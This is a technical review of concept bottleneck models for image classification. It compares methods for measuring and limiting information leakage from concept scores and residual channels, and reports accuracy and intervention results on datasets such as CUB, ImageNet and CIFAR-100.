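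To test this, they replaced every concept name with a phrase such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of the original network on CUB, with only one or two concepts per prediction. When they had Grounding DINO look for every concept in every picture, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names. A low NEC therefore doesn't prevent leakage if the concept labels already encode the class. The same objection may apply to PS-CBM, whose labels also depend on the class.

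De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from the network. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the features. GPT-4.1 names each direction from example pictures, then labels about 1,000 pictures per concept for whether they show it. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

They also replace NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each picture and class, they multiply each concept's score by its weight and ignore the sign. They then count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, and average this count. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top two make up 90% and the top three 96%, so the count is 3, although all five weights are non-zero. With NCC, a class can have many concepts to cover its different appearances, such as a pineapple in a field and a peeled one, while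 each prediction still depends on only a few.

The table shows accuracy at NCC = 5. All the models for a dataset use the same network, a ResNet-18 for the birds and a ResNet-50 for the others. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion pictures in seven classes. The VLG-CBM version used here checks every picture for every concept, which would have taken about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.

| Model | CUB | ISIC | ImageNet |
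|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM, changed | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| M-CBM (De Santis and colleagues) | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The remaining gaps for M-CBM are 3.0, 6.6 and 4.0 points. With the stricter limit of NEC = 5, they are 4.1, 10.0 and 4.9 points. On the birds, M-CBM was less accurate with random names than with real ones at NCC = 5, but roughly as accurate from about NCC = 10. De Santis and colleagues conclude that the limit reduces leakage but does not remove it, since models with random names still do far better than chance.

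### Comparing the gaps

The next table collects comparisons in which the reference classifier and the restricted one use the same vision network.

| Dataset | Vision network | Reference | Restricted | Restriction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Inception-v3 | 82.5% | 80.1% | 112 attributes, joint training | Koh and colleagues |
| CUB | Inception-v3 | 82.5% | 76.0% | 112 attributes, independent training | Koh and colleagues |
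| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 66.8% | LaBo, no limit per class | Zhao and colleagues |
| ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 72.1% | LaBo, no limit per class | Zhao and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.9% | 20,000 words, all used for every class | Sammani and colleagues |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 54.8% | 51.6% | 20,000 words, all used for every class | Sammani and colleagues |
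| ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | Non-linear encoder (SigLIP), teacher | Tapli and colleagues |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.5% | Non-linear encoder (SAIL), teacher | Tapli and colleagues |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 82.3% | Non-linear encoder (SAIL), no teacher | Tapli and colleagues |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 47.3% | 35.4% | Non-linear encoder (SAIL), teacher | Tapli and colleagues |
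| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 47.3% | 33.6% | Non-linear encoder (SAIL), no teacher | Tapli and colleagues |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 72.5% | M-CBM, NEC = 5 | De Santis and colleagues |
| ISIC | ResNet-50 | 79.4% | 69.4% | M-CBM, NEC = 5 | De Santis and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 71.2% | M-CBM, NEC = 5 | De Santis and colleagues |

The accuracy gap depends at least as much on how researchers build the bottleneck as on the dataset. On Places365, it is 3.2 points with 20,000 words and a linear bottleneck, and 13.7 points with a non-linear encoder and no teacher. These results therefore don't establish a single figure for how much accuracy is lost by using human concepts on scenes.

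Only a few experiments change one source of loss and keep the others roughly constant. De Santis and colleagues did this for the concept labels by replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model that produced vaguer names and less reliable labels. They used AUC to measure how well the concept layer predicted its own concepts.

| Dataset | Concept AUC, GPT-4.1 | Concept AUC, InternVL3.5 | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, InternVL3.5 |
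|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.0% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| ISIC | 80.6% | 74.4% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| ImageNet | 88.9% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 56.8% |

On the bird dataset, the concepts became much harder to predict, but class accuracy at NCC = 5 fell by only 2.3 points. A model that identified birds mainly by their named features should have lost more. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the bird and skin datasets are more prone to leakage because telling apart 200 bird classes or seven skin classes takes less information than telling apart ImageNet's 1,000. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 15.4 points. Some of that drop may come from missing concepts rather than poor prediction, since they merged more concepts when the names were vaguer, leaving 1,768 instead of 2,648.

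The autoencoder gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy M-CBM loses through omission, before any concept is named or labeled. Features rebuilt from the autoencoder's directions kept 98.4% of the original network's accuracy on CUB and 96.6% on ImageNet, which are losses of about 1.2 and 2.6 points. M-CBM's total losses at NCC = 5 were 3.0 and 4.0 points. The share due to omission is only approximate, because the final model trains a new concept layer and label predictor that may recover some of the loss.

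Taking concepts from the network also seems to improve accuracy. On ImageNet at NCC = 5, M-CBM, which does this, is 10 points more accurate than the label-free CBM, whose concepts come from a language model. But the two methods also get their labels from different models, and with InternVL3.5's labels M-CBM reached 56.8%, below the label-free CBM's 62.2%. The advantage therefore depends on good labels as well as on the source of the concepts.

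## Can leakage be prevented, and should it be?

Limiting the number of concepts per class restricts how much leaked information a label predictor can use, but the scores still contain that information. Other remedies change the scores or how they are trained, and most of these lower accuracy because some of it came from leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that some leakage is worth keeping when the named concepts don't determine the class.

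### Hard scores, predicted one after another

The simplest remedy is the hard CBM, which rounds each concept score to "present" or "absent". But rounding each concept separately can produce a list that describes no possible bird. For example, if a belly is yellow with probability 0.4, white with 0.35 and grey with 0.25, all three colours round to "absent" and the list gives the belly no colour.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez tackled this in 2022 with an autoregressive CBM, which predicts the concepts in sequence and takes its earlier answers into account:

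p(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

In the belly example, the model first rejects "yellow". The probability of "white" is then 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, so the model accepts it and can rule out "grey". The list is now consistent, but it leaves out yellow, which was the most likely colour.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared the autoregressive CBM with simpler models on CUB. A hard CBM with independent training identified 64.4% of the birds, a soft CBM with joint training 70.8%, and the autoregressive CBM 76.1%. All three got 95.6% of the concepts right, so the autoregressive model is probably more accurate because it predicts more consistent sets of concepts. But a model that has recognised a few attributes can infer the rest from those instead of from the image. Galliamov and colleagues note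 that predicting concepts in sequence makes it harder to keep them separate.

Hard values can block most leakage. Almudévar and colleagues trained models to name the shape of an object in drawn scenes (Shapes3D), using only concepts such as its colour and size, which are nearly useless for this task. An ordinary CBM was right 100% of the time and the autoregressive CBM 29.7%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four shapes.

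Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, also called a residual channel, to recover accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. Researchers disagree about how this affects interventions. Galliamov and colleagues write that the side channel makes the model respond less well to them, while Espinosa Zarlenga lists autoregressive CBMs with a residual among the leaky models that still respond well.

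### Forcing each score to contain only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the CBM objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise any other information it contains.

The minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that score zⱼ gives about the picture x once the concept label cⱼ is known. It sets a target for each score, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score. The penalty then becomes half the squared distance between the score before noise and its target. A weight γ controls the strength of the penalty.

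Suppose the yellow-bellied birds of class 1 score 4 and those of class 0 score 2. The penalty is 0.5 for each bird. With the noise, a threshold at 3 classifies 84% of these birds correctly. If training moves the scores to 3.1 and 2.9, the penalty falls to 0.005, and the same threshold classifies only 54% correctly.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage using properties that were not on the concept list, such as floor colour. They estimated how much the scores reduce uncertainty about these properties for someone who already knows the concept labels. The next table shows the results for Shapes3D and for CUB with 12 of its 27 attribute groups.

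| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy | CUB concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 96.3% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% | 96.2% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 96.1% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% | 95.8% |

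With a low γ, the measured leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but the model still classified every shape correctly. Since the concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, the model's concept scores must have encoded shape. The leakage measure missed this because it covers only the colours of the floor and walls. Conversely, the autoregressive CBM's measured leakage is high because the measure uses unrounded scores, which the label predictor never receives.

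The penalty reduced leakage less on photographs. On the birds, the highest γ lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, while measured leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%, and leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when the pictures are varied.

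One reason may be that the penalty can't reach zero when a concept is hard to recognise. If a belly has a 60% chance of being yellow, the score with the lowest average penalty is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. A clearer picture gets a score closer to 3 or −3. The score therefore still shows how clear the picture is, which may be related to the species.

The fixed targets also make interventions simpler. To mark a concept as present, a user sets its score to 3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to use a percentile of the training scores. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's errors, and minimal CBMs with low or medium γ benefited most from corrections. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, every model leaked little, and corrections helped them all about equally.

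### Penalising information about the picture

Galliamov and colleagues also add an information penalty, but theirs doesn't take the concept label into account. With z for the features, ĉ for the concept scores and Y for the class, they maximise

I(z; ĉ) + I(ĉ; Y) − β I(x; ĉ)

The method aims to keep the information about the class in the concept scores and remove other details of the image. One version directly estimates I(x; ĉ), the mutual information between the image and the scores. The other replaces the information terms with prediction errors and an estimate of the scores' entropy.

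In the earlier example with four kinds of bird, the "yellow belly" score takes four equally common values, so it contains 2 bits of information about the picture. One bit is the belly's colour and the other is the leaked class. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the leaked bit. Galliamov and colleagues penalise both bits, but their second term rewards the leaked one. They use β = 0.5, so leaking the class adds a penalty of 0.5 and a reward of 1. Taken literally, their objective encourages task leakage, although it discourages irrelevant detail.

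The penalty nevertheless improved many of the models. For the soft, jointly trained CBM on CUB, accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and the OIS, the older leakage measure, fell from 4.7 to 2.0 (lower is better). With the more predictive half of the concepts removed, the OIS was 16.3 without the penalty and about 13.3 with it. On aPY, another collection of object photographs, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.0% with one version and 86.0% with the other. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and the autoregressive CBM became slightly less accurate there.

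Keeping less information about the picture probably does not explain these improvements. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of β, with inconclusive results. They also found that ordinary CBMs sometimes kept less information about the picture than the penalised ones, and suggest that the ordinary models had discarded useful details too. The lower OIS is not strong evidence against task leakage, since Debole and colleagues found that models with a good OIS can still leak the class.

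The penalised models did respond better to corrections. Their accuracy rose with each additional group of corrected concepts, while the accuracy of ordinary, jointly trained soft CBMs dipped partway through.

### Confining leakage to parts of a decision tree

The method in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* can confine leakage as well as measure it, because it lets soft scores split a leaf only when the hard concepts can't split it further. Each new leaf must hold at least as many pictures as the first tree required. Otherwise, a leaf might split just because the new tree allows smaller groups.

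One leaf of the CUB tree contained both red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the available concepts could not separate. The extension separated them by thresholding the probability of "solid breast pattern" at 70%. A user can see where the model relies on a soft score and can stop at the first tree's answer instead.

The soft scores in this version come from a concept predictor trained without class labels. The method first calibrates them, so that about 70% of the birds with a score of 0.7 have the concept. People can then understand what a threshold means, although the threshold still doesn't explain why one species gets higher probabilities than the other.

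This control loses most of the accuracy that soft scores would add. With 45 of the 112 CUB attributes, the hard tree identified 46.5% of the birds and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that could use soft scores everywhere reached 55.6%. With scores from a jointly trained CBM, the extended tree reached 56.6%, but joint training adapts the scores to the class, so a score of 0.7 no longer means a 70% probability.

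### Adding a leakage measure to the training loss

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, train their model to reduce the CTL, Parisini and colleagues' measure of task leakage. They square the difference in information between score and label instead of counting negative values as zero, so a score that is less informative about the class than its label is also penalized. Training requires an estimate of the information that changes smoothly with the scores, which sorting scores into bins doesn't provide. They therefore place a small bell curve at each picture's score and add up the curves, once for all pictures and once for each class, then compare the resulting densities.

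They also replace the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) layer, which learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the curves' values to get each class score. This can reduce the leakage that comes from too simple a label predictor when concepts have continuous values, as they did in this study. It would not help with yes-or-no concepts, because a straight line can match any curve at two points. It would therefore not solve the earlier task of detecting when an animal has exactly one of two markings.

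They tested both changes on N24News, where the model sorts news articles with photographs into four categories using 195 concepts. The KAN lowered the CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and roughly halved the concept error. The leakage loss lowered the CTL more, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%.

The results on 15 bird species from CUB are less clear. The table compares the full method with independent training, using a small and a large version of CLIP.

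| Model | Accuracy, small CLIP | CTL, small CLIP | Accuracy, large CLIP | CTL, large CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent CBM | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| Moreau and colleagues | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

The new method was about 13 points more accurate than independent training. But with the large CLIP it leaked more, and its concept error was more than three times as high. The set-up also makes the concepts unusually easy to predict, because each bird came with a text description that the researchers had generated from its attributes.

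The leakage loss has the same gaps as the CTL. It can miss a score that tracks the wrong concept, an error that only the concept loss discourages. It can also miss information that can be recovered only from several scores together.

On N24News, this was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers corrected more concepts. The independent CBM improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Since its label predictor had learned from true concept values, leakage seems an unlikely cause of the decline.

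### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga trained CBMs on CUB with only 22 concepts to see how an incomplete concept list affects accuracy. The independently trained one identified 47.6% of the birds. He thinks few users would accept such a loss, and cites user studies in which people cared more about accuracy than about explanations. He argues that having a language model propose more concepts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the resulting CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and some specialist concepts are hard to put into words.

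His alternative is to allow leakage that survives interventions. He splits the representation of each concept, ĉᵢ, into a part c̄ᵢ that an intervention overwrites and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. If R stands for all the residuals, C for all the concept labels and "−i" for every concept except i, leakage is benign when two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; x | C). The residuals contain everything in the picture that helps predict the class and is missing from the concept labels.
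- Localisation: I(Y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention overwrites adds as much information about the class as the concept's label does.

For example, a model without the concept "scales" could keep the evidence for scales in R. If a user then corrects "four legs", that evidence remains available.

A single soft score cannot hold such a residual. In the example with four kinds of bird, if a user sets the score to the same value for every yellow-bellied bird, the leaked class information is lost, and accuracy on these birds falls from 100% to 50%. Leaked information can remain after a user corrects every concept only if the model stores it separately, such as in additional numbers for each concept or in a residual channel.

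To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual CBM loss:

L = L_CBM + λ_int · L_int

L_int is the average class error after an intervention replaces every concept with its true value. Training with an extremely large λ_int amounts to independent training, except that the label predictor still has the residual. Computing L_int requires one more pass through the label predictor, which increased training time by about 10% for one type of model.

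Under idealised assumptions, he proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. For localisation he offers only a hypothesis, based on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Because each true concept value appears in a fixed place during training, reading it there should be simpler than learning to encode the concept again elsewhere.

He tested this on a hybrid CBM with 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers. Without L_int, the model barely responded to interventions. With λ_int = 5, it responded well and identified 73.3% of the birds before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

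Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the hybrid used its concepts in the same way as the independent CBM. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, nearly as many as two independent CBMs from different training runs (4.45). A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

This is good evidence that the concepts keep their role, but the unnamed numbers could still have a large influence, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid is 25.7 points more accurate than the independent CBM, so on at least a quarter of the pictures it must be right where the other model is wrong. Even when Espinosa Zarlenga gave the independent CBM all 22 true values, it was less accurate than the hybrid with only several corrections. At least some of the hybrid's lead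 must therefore come from information outside the concepts.

In another experiment, he took an ordinary network and repeatedly replaced 22 of its internal numbers with true concept labels while training it on L_int. He never trained these numbers to predict the concepts, but they came to do so with an average AUC of 80.8%. Training a model to use corrections thus also leads it to partly encode the concepts in the numbers being corrected.

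### Corrections that make predictions worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) shows that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that interventions help. It defines harm as the increase in average loss when someone replaces a set of predicted concepts with their true values.

An intervention can do harm even if both conditions hold exactly. Suppose belly colour is unrelated to the class, and the residual contains the class and a copy of the model's own belly prediction. The label predictor gives the right class when the belly score matches this copy and the wrong class when it doesn't. Before any intervention the two always match, so the model always predicts the right class. If the model mistakes a white belly for a yellow one and a user corrects the score, the copy is still yellow, so the two no longer match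 and the model predicts the wrong class.

Verghese and colleagues prove a similar result for models that predict a concept wrongly with any probability p between 0 and ½. The harm, measured as squared error, can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is off by only −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which approaches zero as concept errors become rarer. The proof makes precise a caveat in Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper that good interventions also depend on how the label predictor uses the scores.

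L_int would prevent the harm in the one-concept example, because it trains the label predictor on corrected scores. But with 50 concepts there are 2⁵⁰ sets of corrections, and L_int covers only the one where the user corrects every concept. A radiologist or birdwatcher will usually correct a few concepts and leave the rest. The label predictor then receives a mix of true and predicted values that may never have occurred in training.

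Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss. If ℓ(S) is the class error for a picture after correcting the set of concepts S, they minimise the average of

max(0, ℓ(S and one more concept) − ℓ(S))

This loss is zero whenever the additional correction helps or makes no difference. They can't compute it for every possible set, so they randomly sample sets of different sizes. They use it to train only the residual and the label predictor, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by changing its concept predictions, perhaps making them less accurate.

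The first test of the two losses used artificial data with five known concepts and covered all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful stage. Harm after all corrections was greater when the class depended more on concepts missing from the list.

On the bird dataset CUB, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the 312 available and trained three hybrid CBMs on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

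- Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average class loss by 0.0198.
- With L_int, correcting all of them lowered the loss by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders still included a stage where the loss was higher than before any correction.
- With both losses, 51.4% of the orders included such a stage.

Accuracy before any corrections was about 78% in all three cases. The concept error rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int and was 0.146 with both losses.

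The 91.2% sounds worse than it is because it counts any increase in loss, however small. With L_int alone, the largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054. If the class loss is the usual logarithmic one, this corresponds to multiplying the probability of the right species by about 0.995. With both losses, this increase averaged 0.0004. Because these are averages over many pictures, a correction may still make an individual prediction much worse.

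The results weaken the claim that L_int makes leakage benign. A model can do well when someone corrects every concept and still get worse after the first few corrections, so researchers also need to test models with only some concepts corrected.

### When the pictures change

Correcting a leaky model's concepts may work well on familiar pictures and badly on unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely impair these interventions when the data change, an effect he and colleagues called "leakage poisoning" in 2025. Correcting the concepts doesn't correct the residual, which the model still computes from the unfamiliar picture.

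Suppose a residual identifies birds partly by their background, and two species have the same 22 named attributes. One usually appears on forest paths and the other in coffee shops, as in the altered pictures of Koh and colleagues. When a forest bird is pictured in a coffee shop, a user can correct all 22 attributes, but the residual still favours the wrong species. L_int doesn't discourage this use of background if the backgrounds were reliable during training. It may strengthen it, because it trains the label predictor to choose between the two species after every attribute is correct.

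An independent CBM without a residual can't tell these species apart. But once a user has corrected all 22 attributes, its prediction no longer depends on the background.

Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks rather than a specific objection to leaky CBMs. Ordinary networks do have the same problem, but a strict bottleneck lets users remove the shortcut's influence by correcting the concepts, and a residual takes this option away.

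### Correcting a model or explaining its answer

Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what people need from the model. If a radiologist wants an arthritis grade that improves when she corrects the model's score for "bone spurs", leakage of other information from the x-ray does no harm as long as her corrections still improve the grade. This includes partial corrections and corrections on x-rays from another hospital.

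A hospital that must give patients every reason for a decision has a stricter requirement. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. But concepts that are too few to predict the label accurately can still fully explain what the model did. The independent CBM with 22 attributes misidentified more than half the birds. If its label predictor receives only hard values, though, anyone with those values and the weights can work out why it chose a species, even when that species is wrong.

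In the hybrid CBM, two pictures of birds can have the same 22 concept values and still get different predictions because of the 500 unnamed numbers. We can test for this by looking for pictures with identical concept values and comparing the model's predictions. If the predictions differ, the named concepts don't fully explain them. Even if they agree, the model may have computed the concept values from the wrong evidence, as when Saralajew and colleagues' model used a bird's head to predict the colour of its tail.

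## Can the unnamed remainder be separated out or given names?

The 500 unnamed numbers in Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM raised its accuracy by more than 25 points, but we can't tell from the concepts what those numbers added. Some researchers put this remainder in a separate channel and try to stop that channel from repeating the concepts. Others extract directions from the network's representations and then try to name them.

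### Fitting the remainder after the concepts

The hybrid post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues gives the concepts first claim on the prediction, as ELUDE does. They add the linear residual predictor R only after freezing the concept layer W_c and the label predictor W_F. Apart from constants, the class scores for a feature vector z are

W_F W_c z + R z

A user can drop the second term to see how well the concepts do alone.

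But if R = W − W_F W_c, where W holds the weights of the linear probe, the hybrid is equivalent to the probe. A hybrid built on random letters could therefore give the same answers as one built on bird attributes. The choice of concepts would only change how each class score divides into a named and an unnamed part.

In practice the gain can be small. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested the hybrid on datasets where ordinary post-hoc CBMs had responded poorly to interventions. The residual predictor improved average performance slightly but did not make corrections noticeably more effective. The second result follows from the formula, because correcting a concept score changes only the first term, by the same amount with or without R.

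A correction can even overshoot. Suppose a faint bone spur gets a score of 0.6 instead of 1, and the weight on this score is 1. If the features show that the spur is faint, R can learn to add the missing 0.4. When a radiologist then corrects the score to 1, the total becomes 1.4.

Rocchi and colleagues describe a version that puts the concept scores and the features side by side and trains a single layer on both. This removes the concepts' first claim. If the score is c · z, a weight of 1 on the score has the same effect as the weights c on the features. The two solutions make identical predictions, but only the first responds when someone corrects the concept. (Their version passes the scores through a sigmoid, so the match is only approximate.)

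### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, attach the remainder to the individual concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe how they work. For each concept i, the network computes a score ĉᵢ and two vectors from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent". It mixes the vectors according to the score:

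eᵢ = ĉᵢ eᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ) eᵢ⁻

A neural network then predicts the class from all the mixed vectors.

Suppose a bird has a "yellow belly" score of 0.8, with e⁺ = (2, 1) and e⁻ = (0, −1). The mixture 0.8e⁺ + 0.2e⁻ is (1.6, 0.6), and correcting the score to 1 changes it to (2, 1). For a bird of another species, e⁺ might be (2, −1). When both birds have a score of 1, their vectors still differ in the second number, so a classifier can distinguish them.

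This lets the model keep unnamed information when someone corrects a concept, which a single soft score can't do. It also makes the side channel very large. With 16 numbers per vector, the label predictor would receive 1,792 numbers for the 112 bird attributes. An intervention selects the "present" or "absent" vector, but the network still determines what both vectors contain.

### Why a residual relearns the concepts

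Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, studied a simpler design where the label predictor receives the concept scores and one unnamed vector, the residual r. During training, they gave the label predictor the true concept labels and used the class error to adjust the residual but not the concept predictor. The class error therefore couldn't add information to the concept scores, and any overlap had to come from the residual.

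The residual can still duplicate the concepts, because training to reduce class error favours any information that helps identify the class, even if the concepts already contain it. For birds, the most useful information is the species. With majority-vote labels, the species determines every attribute, so a residual that encodes the species also encodes all the concepts. If a user then corrects an attribute, the residual still encodes the species the model originally inferred.

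They tried three remedies. The first penalises correlation between the concepts and the residual. The second whitens the two, transforming them so that all their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The third penalises the mutual information between them.

### Perpendicular directions and independent information

It may seem enough to make the residual directions perpendicular to the concept directions. But if Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the readings along two directions u and v have covariance

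uᵀ Σ v

This is guaranteed to be zero for perpendicular directions only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the earlier example, where the third feature was always −2.5 times the first, the first and third axes are perpendicular, but either feature's value can be calculated exactly from the other's.

Even uncorrelated readings can share information. Suppose four equally common species have residual values of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and only the outer two have yellow bellies. The average residual is zero both for the species with yellow bellies and for those without, so the correlation is zero. But each species has a different residual, so knowing the residual is enough to tell whether the belly is yellow.

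A linear label predictor can use this information. If it gives each species the score mr − m²/2, where m is that species' residual value, the right species always scores highest. Removing correlation therefore doesn't stop even a single linear layer from bypassing the concept.

Mutual information is zero only when the concepts and the residual are independent. In this example it is 1 bit. Zabounidis and colleagues estimate it with an additional network q, which predicts the residual from the concepts. The penalty is

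average of log q(r | c) for matching pairs − average of log q(r | c) for mismatched pairs

A matching pair comes from one picture, and a mismatched pair combines the concepts of one picture with the residual of another. If the concepts carry no information about the residual, the averages for the two kinds of pair are the same. However, the estimate depends on q, so if q fails to capture a pattern, the penalty may not capture it either.

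Independence can also make the residual harder to name. For CIFAR-100, Zabounidis and colleagues used the 20 superclasses, such as "fish" and "flowers", as concepts. Each superclass contains five classes. An independent residual could number the classes within each superclass from 1 to 5, so that 3 means "ray" for a fish and "rose" for a flower. A residual with a value that always meant "rose" would not be independent, because that value would reveal that the picture shows a flower.

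### What separation did to accuracy and corrections

Zabounidis and colleagues ran three tests to find out which input the models relied on. They replaced the concept scores with true labels in the first test and with the scores of a randomly chosen picture in the second. In the third, they randomised the residual. The bird models in the table used majority-vote labels.

| Dataset | Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
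|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds (CUB) | No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds (CUB) | Ordinary residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds (CUB) | Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
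| Birds (CUB) | Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee x-rays | No residual | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Knee x-rays | Ordinary residual | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Knee x-rays | Whitening | 71% | 90% | 38% | 56% |
| Knee x-rays | Mutual information | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

On CIFAR-100, the model with an ordinary residual was 60% accurate when given each image's own superclass scores and 59% accurate when given another image's scores, so it had evidently learned the superclass again in the residual. With the mutual information penalty, random superclasses reduced accuracy to 8%, and correct ones raised it to 83%.

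The bird results show why corrections alone are a poor test. The whitened model and the model with the mutual information penalty both reached 96% accuracy with true attributes. But the whitened model still got 60% right with random attributes, so it must have used information about the species in the residual. Even the model with the mutual information penalty got 19% right with random attributes, and randomising its residual lowered its accuracy by 32 points, although the true attributes alone are enough to identify the species.

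Compared with an ordinary residual, separating the remainder with a mutual information penalty lowered accuracy on two of these datasets, by three points on the birds and five on the knees. On the knees, it did worse than the model without a residual. The penalty was also harmful when the concept labels were unreliable. With each bird's original labels, the ordinary residual model got 74% right with random attributes and the penalised one 54%, because the penalty made it rely on poor information.

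Across methods, lower mutual information went with better results after correction, at least for larger residuals. On CIFAR-100 with eight residual numbers, mutual information accounted for 88% of the variation in accuracy with true concepts, while correlation accounted for 13%. With one or two residual numbers on the same dataset, neither measure accounted for more than 20%.

In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to five datasets, including CelebA. They report that ordinary residuals overlap significantly with the concepts, and that the mutual information method makes models rely on their concepts again "without sacrificing predictive performance". These results are more favourable than the 2023 results for birds and knees.

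### How often does the side channel change the answer?

Debot and Marra directly measure how much a model relies on its side channel. In "bottleneck mode", they replace the side channel's contents with values that don't depend on the picture, for example by averaging the prediction over side-channel values from the training set. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of pictures for which this leaves the predicted class unchanged.

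They use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the score. For n test pictures, the probability that the measured share differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). They say that a measured score of 60% on 1,000 pictures gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality gives about 56% to 64%. The narrower interval would take about 4,600 pictures.

A high SIS can also be misleading when one class is much more common. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of the faces in a collection as young. If bottleneck mode always outputs "young", the SIS is 80%, even though the concepts contribute nothing.

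Models trained only for accuracy used their side channels heavily, even when the concepts were enough to determine the answer. In one task, a model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits, and the digits are the concepts. Models with a neural network as label predictor still relied on the side channel. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes, these models stopped relying on it and lost little accuracy.

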